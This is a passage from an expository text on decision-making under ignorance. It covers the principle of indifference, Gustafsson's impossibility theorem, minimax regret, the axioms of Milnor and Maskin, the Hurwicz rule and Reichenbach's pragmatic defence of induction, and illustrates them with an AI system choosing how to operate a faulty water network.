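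With continuous quantities, the trouble arises even if nobody adds a column. In an example that Keynes takes from von Kries, we know only that the specific volume of a substance, the space it takes up per unit of mass, is between 1 and 3. Spreading probability evenly over that range makes the volume as likely to be below 2 as above it. The density is 1 divided by the specific volume, so it is between 1/3 and 1. Spreading probability evenly over that range instead makes the density as likely to be below 2/3 as above it. A density of 2/3 corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5, so the volume is now as likely to be below 1.5 as above it, which contradicts the first result.

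Suppose an AI system controls a valve, and each turn raises the pressure by between 1 and 3 units, so each unit of pressure takes between one third of a turn and a full turn. A manoeuvre is worth 60 if a turn adds less than 2 units and 0 otherwise, while holding is worth 40. If the system spreads probability evenly over units per turn, the manoeuvre has a one-half chance of success and an expected payoff of 30, so holding is better. Spreading probability evenly over turns per unit raises the chance to three quarters and the expected payoff to 45, which makes the manoeuvre better. The two descriptions contain the same information, and engineers could reasonably use either.

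In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a well-known puzzle of this sort about chords of a circle. He wanted to exclude every problem with infinitely many alternatives. That would exclude the valve problem, but not the one with crossed wires and sign errors, which has only four columns.

### Binmore's objection and Gustafsson's theorem

In 2009 the economist Ken Binmore argued that the splitting problem is fatal to the Laplace Rule. According to Gustafsson, Binmore asks why someone completely ignorant about the states should accept that duplicates of a state are different states with equal probabilities. He thinks splitting a state into duplicates should never change how two options rank. The mathematician John Milnor had formulated this condition in 1954, reasoning that it matters which states are possible but not how often the table lists them. Gustafsson includes the condition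 among the axioms Binmore considers indispensable, but Filomeno writes that neither Milnor nor Binmore considers it indispensable.

Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because it would also rule out every plausible rival to the Laplace Rule. He shows that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- Splitting: dividing a state into two duplicates does not change how two options rank.
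- Symmetry: if only two options are available, and they differ only in that the payoffs of two states have changed places, they are equally good.
- Added options: making another option available does not change how the first two rank.
- Strong dominance: an option that dominates another is better.
- Transitivity: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

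The proof starts with two options and two states. Option A pays 2 in State 1 and 1 in State 2, and option B pays 1 and 2. By symmetry, they are equally good. Now split State 2 into duplicates, 2a and 2b, so that A pays 2, 1, 1 and B pays 1, 2, 2. By the splitting condition, they are still equally good. Then add an option C:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
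| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By the condition on added options, A and B remain equally good. When B and C are compared on their own, symmetry makes them equally good, because C has the payoffs of B with the first and last exchanged. Bringing A back doesn't change that, so transitivity makes A and C equally good. But C has the same payoff as A in States 1 and 2b and a higher one in 2a, so by strong dominance C is better than A. The five conditions therefore contradict one another.

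Every rule has to violate at least one of these conditions. The Laplace rule and leximin violate the splitting condition. Maximin satisfies it but violates strong dominance. For example, maximin ranks Probe and Crawl equally because both have a worst payoff of 20, even though Probe dominates Crawl. The Hurwicz rule also violates strong dominance, and minimax regret violates both strong dominance and the condition on added options.

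So some rules ignore splitting, and Gustafsson claims that none of them is plausible. That depends on how bad it is to give up one of the other conditions, and the harm can be fairly small. For example, one rule prefers the option with the higher worst payoff and, when the worst payoffs are equal, prefers one option to another only if it dominates it. This rule meets the first four conditions but violates transitivity, because it makes A as good as B and B as good as C, but C better than A. Its strict preferences are still transitive, though, and it can still be used to choose from the table, by rejecting A and taking either of the others. Someone who cares a lot about ignoring splitting may well accept this violation of transitivity.

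Another response is to reject symmetry. A chooser who suspends judgement about which state holds might say that A and B are incomparable rather than equally good. Gustafsson answers that when two options differ only by an exchange of payoffs, each advantage of one has an exact counterpart in the other, so there is no rational basis for refusing to compare them. He also points out that symmetry doesn't presuppose equal probabilities, since maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule all satisfy it.

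The theorem refutes the objection that the Laplace Rule has a defect its rivals avoid without giving anything up. But Gustafsson acknowledges that the choice of columns is still just as arbitrary. In the water network, someone still has to decide whether to count Reversed once, twice or three times, and the system's choice depends on that decision.

### Which states count as different

The Laplace Rule would be much easier to defend if there were one correct way to divide the states. Keynes proposed that the principle should not apply to two alternatives if we know that either can be split into further alternatives of the same form. This handles the populations example, because if we define "country" so that no country contains another, a man is as likely to live in one as in another. It also explains what went wrong with the valve. Every range of values contains smaller ranges, so the principle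 does not apply to ranges.

For the water network, Keynes's condition means that the developer cannot treat Reversed as a single alternative, because it divides into crossed wires and sign errors. Crossed wires divide further by junction, and Familiar and Shifted have causes of their own. The system would need a complete list of the ways the controls can respond, broken down into indivisible causes, which would require knowing far more about the fault than it does. Keynes concedes that often no finite number of divisions produces indivisible alternatives.

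A more obvious remedy is to merge two states if each available option has the same payoff in both. The two kinds of Reversed would then count as one, and the system would choose Reuse. Suppose an engineer then adds an option to reload the valve software, which fixes a sign error but not crossed wires. The two columns now differ, so the system has to keep the states separate, and adding the option has changed the ranking of two others by moving Probe ahead of Reuse.

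Gustafsson avoids this by counting two states as different if some possible option, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. Outcomes count as different unless rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. Crossed wires and sign errors are then two states from the start, whether or not the system can reload the software. But almost any further split would also count, because one can imagine an option whose outcome depends on it, such as a bet on the exact temperature of the third valve. Gustafsson admits that the number of states would probably explode. The columns would no longer depend on which options are available, but nobody could draw up the resulting table, and nothing ensures that Familiar, Shifted and Reversed would split into the same number of states.

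Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, objects that Gustafsson's proposal can give absurd advice even when the chooser has evidence. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can win £1 by betting either that the next raven is black or that it isn't. A raven can fail to be black in many more ways than it can be black, and possible options distinguish all of them, so the proposal tells you to bet against black. Gustafsson could reply that someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens is not ignorant, and that his rule covers only states without probabilities. He would then need to explain how the observations produced a probability, and starting from equal probabilities for every possible sequence of colours would not explain it.

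Schwarz prefers an idea from the philosopher Roger White, who gives two states the same probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. This works well for the ravens, because the evidence clearly favours black. It is less helpful for the water network, where the system has no evidence that favours either Reversed or crossed wires over Familiar. It cannot give all three the same probability, since crossed wires are only one way for the controls to be reversed. Someone has to judge which of the two comparisons is neutral, and total ignorance provides no basis for that judgement.

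### Can an agent do without probabilities?

Many Bayesians would say that the search for rules under ignorance is misguided. Schwarz doubts that a decision-maker is ever unable to assign probabilities, even vague ones. He still thinks studying such situations is useful. In his view, the rules that do without probabilities are all "terrible", which shows why every rational agent needs probabilities.

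His main example is a discarded plastic bag in a park. Someone who knows no more about the bag than you do offers you a deal. If it contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials written on it in green ink, you pay a penny, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. Under maximin, you should refuse because you might lose the penny. Refusing would maximize expected money only if you were more than 99.999999 per cent sure the bag held the tetrahedron.

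This is a good argument against maximin, but Schwarz notes that there are infinitely many other rules. He relies on Gustafsson's theorem to cover them, and he acknowledges its limits. Some philosophers think that a risk-averse agent may violate strong dominance, and that a polite one may violate the condition on added options, for example by declining the largest slice of cake. Schwarz answers that the theorem also covers an agent that cares about neither risk nor manners. But he concedes that giving up the splitting condition may not be terrible, so he has not shown that every rule without probabilities is bad. He excludes the Laplace Rule combined with White's idea from his criticism because this combination first gives the agent degrees of belief and then has the agent act on them.

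Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, argues for equal probabilities more directly, by showing that two of the axioms behind expected utility imply the principle. Anyone who accepts these axioms for choices under ignorance, knows the possible states and has no information about their plausibility must act as if all the states had the same known probability. Critics dispute whether the axioms apply to such choices.

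Critics reply that equal probabilities represent knowledge that an ignorant agent doesn't have. If each state has probability one third, the water system should expect Reuse to do better than Hold two times out of three, but nothing it knows supports that figure. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, holds that complete ignorance "is not a probability distribution". He derives this from the principle of indifference itself. If we apply the principle to every way of dividing the possibilities, we must believe every possibility, single or combined, to the same degree. No probability distribution can do this, as in Giang's argument about empty beliefs. For Norton, the conflicting answers about the British Isles would show that probabilities are the wrong way to represent ignorance, and we could keep the principle itself.

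This seems right as an account of belief, but the system still has to do something with its valves, and a state of belief that treats every possibility alike doesn't favour any option. Filomeno tries to compare possibilities without assigning them numbers. In his example, Indiana Jones faces ten chests, one of which contains treasure, and must choose between a path to two of them and a path to the other eight. Jones should suspend judgement, so he shouldn't have a degree of belief of 0.1 in each chest, because that would be a judgement. Filomeno argues that Jones should nevertheless be more confident in the eight than in the two, since each extra chest can only improve his chance of being right.

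Filomeno's norm would make the water network's system more confident in "Familiar or Shifted" than in Reversed. He would not turn this comparison into numbers, but any probabilities that agree with it put Reversed below one half, which gives Probe a higher expected payoff than Hold. The comparison doesn't determine whether Reuse is better than Probe. It also depends on how the states are divided into columns. If Reversed were split into two kinds, there would be two states on each side and neither group would be larger. Filomeno accepts this, and restricts his norm to cases where we know which possibilities are real, meaning that each has some objective chance of occurring. Such possibilities are easy to count in the chest example, but usually not when a system faces unfamiliar faults.

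### States missing from the list

All of this assumes a list of states. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) thinks that attempts to apply the principle fail because they take for granted that the list will never need revision. He asks how anyone could be so sure of the list while knowing nothing about how likely its members are. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the standard basis for Bayesian decision theory, called it "preposterous" to use his own theory outside what he named a small world. In a small world, the decision-maker can examine in advance the implications of everything they might later learn, which is impossible in a network with faults that nobody has thought of.

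The developer could add a placeholder column, Other, like the one Eichberger and Guerdjikova propose. The principle gives Other a probability of one quarter. But if the developer then divides Reversed in two, the probability of Other falls to one fifth, although knowing two causes of reversal is no evidence that the list is more complete. The choice could also easily depend on guesses about the payoffs in Other, the column the system knows least about. Reuse is only five points ahead of Probe in total across the other columns, so the system should switch to Probe if Probe would do more than five points better than Reuse in Other.

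Binmore proposes that, just after a surprise, the system keep its old probabilities and use them to set bounds on the probability of the new event. Suppose the system has given one third to each of its three states, and then learns that the pressure sensors may be corrupted. The lower probability of corruption is the probability of the largest old event that guarantees it, and the upper probability is that of the smallest old event that includes every case of it. If sensors can fail in any of the three states, these bounds are 0 and 1, which don't narrow the probability at all. If a technician knows that they fail only when the controls are reversed, the upper probability falls to one third.

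To evaluate an option, the system would then use a weighted average of the two bounds. With equal weights, corruption counts for one half in the first case and one sixth in the second, but the weights are a matter of attitude, like the number *a* in the Hurwicz rule. Binmore finds a geometric mean more attractive than an arithmetic one. Corruption would then seem to count for 0 in both cases, because its lower probability is 0, and the system would again disregard the possibility it had just discovered.

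## Minimax regret, and what the axioms prove about the rules

Hold is worth 40 to the water network in every state, but choosing it costs the town more in some states than in others. In Reversed, no option pays more than 40. In Familiar, the recovery procedure would have paid 100. Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a chooser should look at this shortfall instead of the payoff itself. The regret of an option *o* in a state *s* is the best available payoff in that state minus the option's own payoff:

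regret(*o*, *s*) = max*ₚ* *u*(*p*, *s*) − *u*(*o*, *s*),

where *p* ranges over all the available options. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret here is only a difference between two payoffs, so the rule applies equally well to a machine that feels nothing.

### The regret table

The best available payoffs are 100 in Familiar, 70 in Shifted and 40 in Reversed. Subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives its regrets:

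| Option | Familiar | Shifted | Reversed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Reuse | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Probe | 35 | 0 | 20 | 35 |

The system should choose Probe, because it will then never score more than 35 points below the best it could have done. The margin over Reuse is small. If the engineers had valued full service at 106 instead of 100, Probe's largest regret would be 41, and the system should choose Reuse instead.

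In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) argues that an option's largest regret measures how much harm a chooser can suffer from not knowing the true state. An option with a small largest regret is close to the best one whichever state holds. Maximin does not guarantee this, because it compares an option's worst payoff with those of other options, even if the worst payoffs occur in different states.

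Planners of flood defences, waste facilities and energy systems often use minimax regret, sometimes under the name "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, illustrate one advantage of the rule with an example from British energy policy. Nobody knows how many homes will use hydrogen for heating in 2040. If many do, someone will have to pay for a hydrogen network, however many power stations the planner builds. That cost could make the hydrogen scenario the worst one and so determine a maximin choice about power stations. It doesn't affect a minimax regret choice, because it is the same for every option and so cancels out of the regrets.

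The same thing can happen in the water network. Suppose an insurer pays the town the equivalent of 50 points if the controls turn out to be reversed, whatever the system did. The worst payoffs become 40 for Hold, 50 for Reuse and 65 for Probe, so maximin switches from Hold to Probe. The regrets don't change. The trickle of water that Probe might save in Burst also has little effect on minimax regret. It adds a regret of 1 to Hold and Reuse in that column and leaves their largest regrets at 60 and 40.

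Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest maximum cost, which is maximin for costs, led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret led to 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would lead to 0.325, the lowest possible in this test because the scenarios are equally likely. Minimax regret came close to that without using the probabilities, although the test covers only very small problems.

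### Choosing at random

The system can reduce its largest expected regret if it may choose at random. Suppose it runs Reuse with 60 per cent probability and Hold with 40 per cent. Its expected regret is 0.4 × 60 = 24 in Familiar, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 in Shifted, and 0.6 × 40 = 24 in Reversed.

No other mixture has a lower maximum expected regret. If Familiar has a probability of 0.4 and Reversed 0.6, Hold and Reuse each have an expected regret of 24, and Probe has 26. Every mixture of the three therefore averages at least 24 over these two states, so its expected regret must be at least 24 in one of them. The best mixture gives Probe zero probability, even though Probe is the best choice without randomising.

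However, 24 is only an expectation. After the draw, the system will either hold and possibly fall 60 points short, or run Reuse and possibly fall 40 points short. Both are worse than Probe's 35, so a town with one network and one fault could reasonably prefer Probe. The mixture makes more sense for an operator of a hundred networks that all develop the same fault at once. Running Reuse in sixty networks and holding in the other forty guarantees an average shortfall of at most 24.

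Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends this kind of diversification for public policy. Suppose a planner must divide a population between treatments A and B, knowing only that the average benefit of A is between *L*ᴀ and *U*ᴀ, and that of B between *L*ʙ and *U*ʙ. If either could be the better treatment, minimax regret assigns B to the fraction

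(*U*ʙ − *L*ᴀ) / [(*U*ʙ − *L*ᴀ) + (*U*ᴀ − *L*ʙ)].

If A is worth exactly 40, like Hold, and B is worth anything from 0 to 100, like Reuse, the fraction of people given B is 60/(60 + 40), or 60 per cent. Maximin would give everyone A. Diversifying guarantees that some people receive the worse treatment, but it avoids giving it to everyone.

### An option that nobody chooses

Now suppose an engineer adds an option called Invert, which runs the recovery procedure with every command reversed. It pays 85 if the controls work backwards and 0 otherwise. The best available payoff in Reversed rises from 40 to 85, and the regrets become:

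| Option | Familiar | Shifted | Reversed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Reuse | 0 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Probe | 35 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Invert | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

The system doesn't choose Invert, which has the largest regret, but adding it to the table moves the choice from Probe to Hold.

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called this a very serious objection to minimax regret. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the condition about added options in Gustafsson's theorem is a version of it.

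The violation in the water network is extreme. Hold loses to each of the other options when the system compares them in pairs, yet it wins when all four are in the table. In the pairwise comparisons, Hold's largest regret is 60 to Reuse's 40, 30 to Probe's 20, and 45 to Invert's 40. The violation was present even before Invert was added. In a choice between Reuse and Probe alone, Reuse wins with a largest regret of 20 to Probe's 35. Probe won the original table only because Hold was also in it and gave Reuse a larger regret in Reversed.

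Anderson and Zachary point out that pairwise comparisons can even form a cycle. Suppose A yields 3, 3 and 0 in three states, B yields 1, 4 and 1, and C yields 2 in each. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In each comparison, the winner's largest regret is 1 and the loser's is 2.

They worry most about choices where interested parties supply the options. A firm bidding for a public project could submit a second bid that it doesn't expect to win, to raise the regret of a rival's bid. An AI system that generates its own list of plans has no such rival, but its choice could still depend on how many far-fetched plans it happened to consider. Minimax regret is therefore sensitive to how someone lists the options, much as the equal-probability rule is sensitive to how someone lists the states.

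Defenders of minimax regret question the principle itself. According to Manski, the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that one cannot judge a rule by such a condition without considering the context of the choice. Manski thinks violations should be judged by their effect on welfare. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it, so the system that switches from Probe to Hold doesn't move to an option that is sure to do no better. Manski also notes that Chernoff gave no argument for the principle beyond his own sense of what is reasonable.

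Invert does change something relevant to the choice. Before, the system could lose at most 40 points by not knowing that the controls were reversed, but now it can lose 85. A chooser who wants to limit the loss from ignorance has a reason to reconsider. This explains why the ranking may depend on which options are available, but it doesn't help with the second bid. The planner there may end up with a worse project because a firm manipulated the list, and that loss of welfare counts against the rule by Manski's own standard.

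### Using evidence

Manski's practical reason for preferring minimax regret to maximin is that it makes better use of data. Suppose a recovery procedure has a payoff of 100 if it works and 0 if it fails. Its success rate is unknown, and holding has a payoff of 40. Before acting, the system can test the procedure on a rig where it has the same success rate as in the network.

Following Wald, the system evaluates whole plans before it sees any results. One plan might run the procedure only after 100 successes in 100 tests. If the true success rate were 30 per cent, that result would be almost impossible, but its probability would still be above zero. The plan's expected payoff would therefore be very slightly below 40, whereas always holding guarantees exactly 40. Under maximin, the system therefore holds regardless of the test results. Savage had this sort of case in mind when he called the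 rule "ultrapessimistic".

Minimax regret rules out always holding, which has a regret of 60 if the procedure always works. With one test, the maximum expected regret falls to 9 if the system runs the procedure after a success and holds after a failure. This maximum occurs at a success rate of 70 per cent, where the test fails 30 per cent of the time and holding then gives up 30 points. Manski reports that in common clinical trials with equal numbers of patients on each treatment, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

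But minimax regret can also ignore data. Manski describes a result that Jörg Stoye proved in 2009 about patients who differ in a continuous measurement, such as exact blood pressure. If the chooser makes no assumption about how a treatment's effect varies with blood pressure, nobody in the trial is quite like the next patient, and minimax regret disregards the trial entirely. A chooser who maximises expected payoff with a certain worst-case prior disregards it too. An AI system that describes every situation in fine detail faces the same problem, unless its designers assume that similar situations have similar results.

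### Milnor's conditions

Chernoff's objection, the split columns and the Burst state all have the same form. In each case, a rule violates a condition that seems reasonable. The axiomatic method makes such arguments systematic: a theorist first states a set of conditions, or axioms, and then proves which rules satisfy all of them. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, carried out one of the first studies of this kind. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's main conditions, which in plain words are:

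- Ranking: in any table, the rule orders the options from best to worst, possibly with ties.
- Symmetry: the names and order of the options and states make no difference.
- Better everywhere: an option that pays more than another in every state is better.
- Linearity: multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every payoff, makes no difference.
- Continuity: if one option is at least as good as another in a series of tables, and the payoffs in these tables get closer and closer to those of a final table, it is at least as good in the final table.
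- Added options: making another option available does not change how the existing ones rank.
- Column bonus: adding the same amount to every payoff in one column makes no difference.
- Duplicate columns: deleting a column that repeats another makes no difference.
- Mixing: if two options are equally good, an option that pays halfway between them in every state is at least as good as either.

Two further conditions matter for Maskin's own results:

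- Dominance: an option that dominates another is better. This is the condition that Gustafsson calls strong dominance, and it is more demanding than "better everywhere".
- Level states: adding a state in which all the options pay the same makes no difference.

Equal probabilities, maximin, leximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all satisfy ranking, symmetry, linearity and "better everywhere". They differ on the rest:

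| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Leximin | Hurwicz, 0 < *a* < 1 | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Added options | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column bonus | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Duplicate columns | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mixing | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dominance | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Level states | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

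The insurance payment of 50 points is a column bonus, and Burst in its original form is a level state. Equal probabilities fail only one condition in this table, but counting failures proves little, because the conditions may not be equally important and a theorist could easily add more.

Milnor proved that some groups of these conditions leave only one rule. Several rules satisfy ranking, symmetry, "better everywhere" and added options. Adding the column bonus condition to these four leaves only equal probabilities. Adding continuity, duplicate columns and mixing instead leaves only maximin. If we then replace mixing with linearity, the Hurwicz rule remains, with *a* anywhere from 0 to 1.

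None of the conditions that lead to equal probabilities mentions a probability or an average. A comparison of Reuse with Probe shows where the average comes from. Symmetry, ranking and the added options condition together imply that rearranging one option's payoffs among the states leaves it as good as before. The column bonus condition lets us subtract the same number from both options in any column. We can alternate between these two steps:

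| Step | Reuse | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 100, 60, 0 | 65, 70, 20 |
| Put each option's payoffs in ascending order | 0, 60, 100 | 20, 65, 70 |
| Subtract 0, 60 and 70 from the columns | 0, 0, 30 | 20, 5, 0 |
| Put in ascending order again | 0, 0, 30 | 0, 5, 20 |
| Subtract 20 from the last column | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Put in ascending order again | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 5 |
| Subtract 5 from the last column | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

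Reuse now dominates Probe, so it is better. "Better everywhere" also proves this, in a few more steps. None of the steps changes the difference between the two totals, which is 160 − 155 = 5. The option with the higher total, and so the higher average, always ranks higher. In effect, the conditions make a point in one state worth as much as a point in any other, as equal probabilities do.

Minimax regret is also the only rule that satisfies a set of eight axioms from Stoye, which Anderson and Zachary describe. The set includes weaker versions of the added options condition. Under one of these, if every state has an existing option that does at least as well as the new one, adding the new option cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. Invert does better than every existing option in the Reversed state, so this version allows it to change the choice from Probe to Hold.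 Someone who finds this version sufficient has no reason to object to the switch.

### Why only the best and worst payoffs might matter

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that four conditions together exclude both equal probabilities and minimax regret. Denœux (2019) sets out the conditions in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. First, if any of the options chosen from a long list also appear on a shorter list taken from it, they are exactly the options to choose from the shorter list. Second, relabelling the options or states must make no difference. Third, deleting a duplicate state must make no difference. Fourth, any option that dominates a chosen option is also chosen, and any option that a rejected option dominates is also rejected. This is a weak form of dominance, because it allows an option to tie with one that it dominates.

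Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that the choice depends only on each option's best and worst payoffs. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a short version of the proof. For Probe, whose payoffs are 65, 70 and 20, the theorem implies that the 65 is irrelevant.

We start with two other options, one paying 70, 20 and 20, and the other paying 20, 70 and 70. The last two columns are duplicates, so we can delete one, which leaves the first option paying 70 and 20 and the second paying 20 and 70. They now differ only in how we label the states, so they are equally good, and they must have been equally good before the deletion.

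Rearranging these two options' payoffs among the three states doesn't affect how good they are, so an option that pays 20, 70 and 20 is exactly as good as one that pays 70, 70 and 20. Probe pays at least as much as the first in every state and no more than the second in any, so it must be exactly as good as both. The system would therefore be indifferent between Probe and the first option, which is identical except that it pays 45 points less in Familiar.

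Assigning equal probabilities conflicts with this argument at the step where we delete the duplicate column, because the two options average 36.7 and 53.3 before the deletion and both average 45 afterwards. Duplicate columns don't affect minimax regret, which ranks the two options equally when they are the only ones available. But the proof combines several pairwise comparisons and applies the result to the full table, which is valid only if a comparison doesn't depend on the other available options. In the original table, lowering Probe's payoff in Familiar to 20 would raise Probe's largest regret from 35 to 80, and the system would choose Reuse.

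The theorem allows other rules besides the Hurwicz rule. The weight on the best payoff could vary, for instance with the gap between the best and worst payoffs, and the choice would still depend only on those two payoffs.

Giang describes a later theorem by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions. They represent an option by the set of its possible payoffs, so Probe is {20, 65, 70}. They assume that raising one payoff in a set never makes the set worse, and that very small changes in the payoffs don't cause a jump in the ranking. The set approaches {20, 70} whether we raise 65 towards 70 or lower it towards 20, so the value of the middle payoff can make no difference. But a set of payoffs doesn't record how many states yield each one. Representing options this way therefore builds in something like the duplicate columns condition, and anyone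 who rejects that condition can reject the representation too.

Denœux finds the conflict with these conditions a convincing reason to reject equal probabilities and minimax regret, and sees the theorem as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. But the Hurwicz rule has another defect, which Giang considers especially serious for computer programs. A planning program usually works backwards, evaluating the later stages of a plan first and then treating their values as payoffs in the earlier stages. Under the Hurwicz rule, this can give a different answer from evaluating the plan as a whole.

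With *a* = 0.45 in the water network, the full table gives scores of 45 for Reuse, 42.5 for Probe and 40 for Hold, so the system should choose Reuse. Now suppose that after choosing, the system will learn whether the controls are reversed and, if they aren't, will later learn whether they are Familiar or Shifted. Working backwards, it first scores each option over Familiar and Shifted, which gives 78 for Reuse, 67.25 for Probe and 40 for Hold. It then combines these scores with the payoffs in Reversed, which gives 35.1 for Reuse, 41.3 for Probe and 40 for Hold. The system should now choose Probe, although neither the options nor the information available when it chooses has changed. Expected payoffs don't have this problem as long as the probabilities stay the same. Maximin doesn't have it either, since the lowest of several minima is the overall minimum.

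### What payoffs measure

Maskin's two main results show how much depends on what the payoffs mean. Both assume the axioms of ranking, added options, symmetry, dominance and level states, but not duplicate columns.

In one result, where the payoffs measure how good the outcomes are, Maskin adds continuity and linearity to the shared conditions and shows that only the rule of equal probabilities satisfies them all. (The printed theorem omits linearity, but the proof relies on it.) The proof uses continuity and level states to show that the chooser must score each payoff and add up the scores. Symmetry implies that the scoring is the same in every state, and dominance implies that higher payoffs get higher scores. Linearity then makes the scores proportional to the payoffs, apart from a constant. Without linearity, the rule could, for example, add up the square roots of the payoffs. The totals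 in the water network would then be 19.0 for Hold, 17.7 for Reuse and 20.9 for Probe, so the system would choose Probe.

In the other result, the payoffs only rank the outcomes. Maskin replaces continuity and linearity with a condition called ordinality, which requires the choice to stay the same under any change in the numbers that preserves their order. For instance, the choice must be the same whether full service is worth 100 or 1,000, as long as it remains the best outcome. Only leximin and leximax satisfy both ordinality and the shared conditions. Leximax compares the best payoffs first, then the second best, and so on. To exclude it, Maskin adds "weak pessimism", which requires the chooser to prefer, at least once, an option with a lower best payoff than one it rejects.

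Maskin proves this by treating each state as a person and an option's payoff in that state as the person's welfare under a social policy. An existing theorem about fairness between people then applies to decisions under ignorance. This is why Rawls's arguments about the worst-off person so closely resemble arguments about the worst state. The result requires many grades of outcome. For the case of only three grades, Maskin constructs another rule that satisfies every condition. This rule mostly agrees with leximin, but prefers one bad and two good outcomes to three middling ones.

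If the payoffs in the water network only ranked the outcomes, a designer who accepted the shared conditions and was even slightly pessimistic would have to use leximin and choose Hold. Since the payoffs measure the outcomes, the designer can average them and choose Reuse. The designer can still use leximin, but only by giving up continuity. So the choice between these two rules depends partly on whether the payoffs measure the outcomes or only rank them, which the designer can investigate.

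### What the theorems settle

If a theorem proves that certain conditions lead to a rule, anyone who rejects the rule must reject at least one of the conditions. Denœux uses Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem as a reason to accept the Hurwicz rule. The blogger who presents the short proof likes Hurwicz's approach but thinks that looking only at extremes is too restrictive, and so plans to re-examine the conditions. Both responses are consistent with the theorem.

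No rule can satisfy all of Milnor's conditions, because the column bonus condition leads to equal probabilities, which violate the duplicate columns condition. Gustafsson's theorem shows that replacing the column bonus condition with dominance doesn't help. A critic who shows that a rule violates one condition must therefore also show that this is worse than the violations that the alternatives require.

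Maskin thinks the duplicate columns condition expresses complete ignorance better than any other. Even if he is right, whether to average the payoffs still depends on what the chooser wants from a rule. Manski prefers to start by asking how a choice will affect welfare, and regards axioms as a way to interpret choices rather than prescribe them. His approach doesn't produce a unique answer either, because a high guaranteed payoff and a small maximum regret are both intelligible aims. In the water network, the first leads to Hold and the second to Probe.

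Savage changed his mind about which conditions to accept. The axioms he published in 1954 require a chooser to act on personal probabilities, which minimax regret doesn't use. In the later edition of his *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices. He had come to think studying which procedures avoid being dominated leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

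## Meta-induction, or following the methods with the best record

Meta-induction gives the most weight to whichever of a system's existing methods for forecasting or acting have done best so far, whereas maximin, equal probabilities and minimax regret all start from a table of options and states. The approach came out of a debate about induction, the practice of projecting observed patterns onto unobserved cases. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we cannot show induction to be reliable without assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is what we wanted to show.

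### Reichenbach's wager

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument, but thought it was still sensible to use induction. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) describes his comparison with a fisherman who goes to sea without knowing whether he will find any fish. The fisherman should take his net, because he may catch something and loses nothing by carrying it.

Reichenbach defended the straight rule, which estimates that an event's long-run frequency equals the frequency observed so far. If 70 of the first 100 valves tested were sound, the rule estimates 70 per cent. If the frequency approaches a limit as cases accumulate, the rule's estimates will get as close to that limit as anyone could want. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Reichenbach therefore concluded that induction will succeed if any method will.

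Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, restates this as a decision under ignorance:

| Option | Nature is uniform enough | Nature is not uniform enough |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Success | Failure |
| Do not use induction | Possible success | Failure |

Success is better than possible success, which is better than failure. The worst outcome in both rows is failure, so maximin ranks them equally. Shaffer therefore uses leximin, which breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. These are success for induction and possible success for the alternative, so leximin favors induction. Induction also dominates the alternative, because it does better in the first column and equally well in the second. Shaffer notes that one could make the same argument for any other inductive rule. The argument therefore supports using induction, but not choosing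 one inductive rule over another.

The weak point is the bottom right cell. As Sterkenburg recounts in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, a critic named Herz objected in 1936 that events without a limiting frequency may still be predictable. In a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, the share of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every event. A clairvoyant, if there were one, could predict even events with no pattern.

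To see what this does to the argument, we can list separately the cases where some particular other method works and where it fails:

| Option | Uniform, other method works | Uniform, other method fails | Not uniform, other method works | Not uniform, other method fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Other method | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |

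Induction dominates in Reichenbach's argument because the argument leaves out the third column. When that column is included, each row has two successes and two failures, so leximin, equal probabilities and minimax regret all rank the rows equally.

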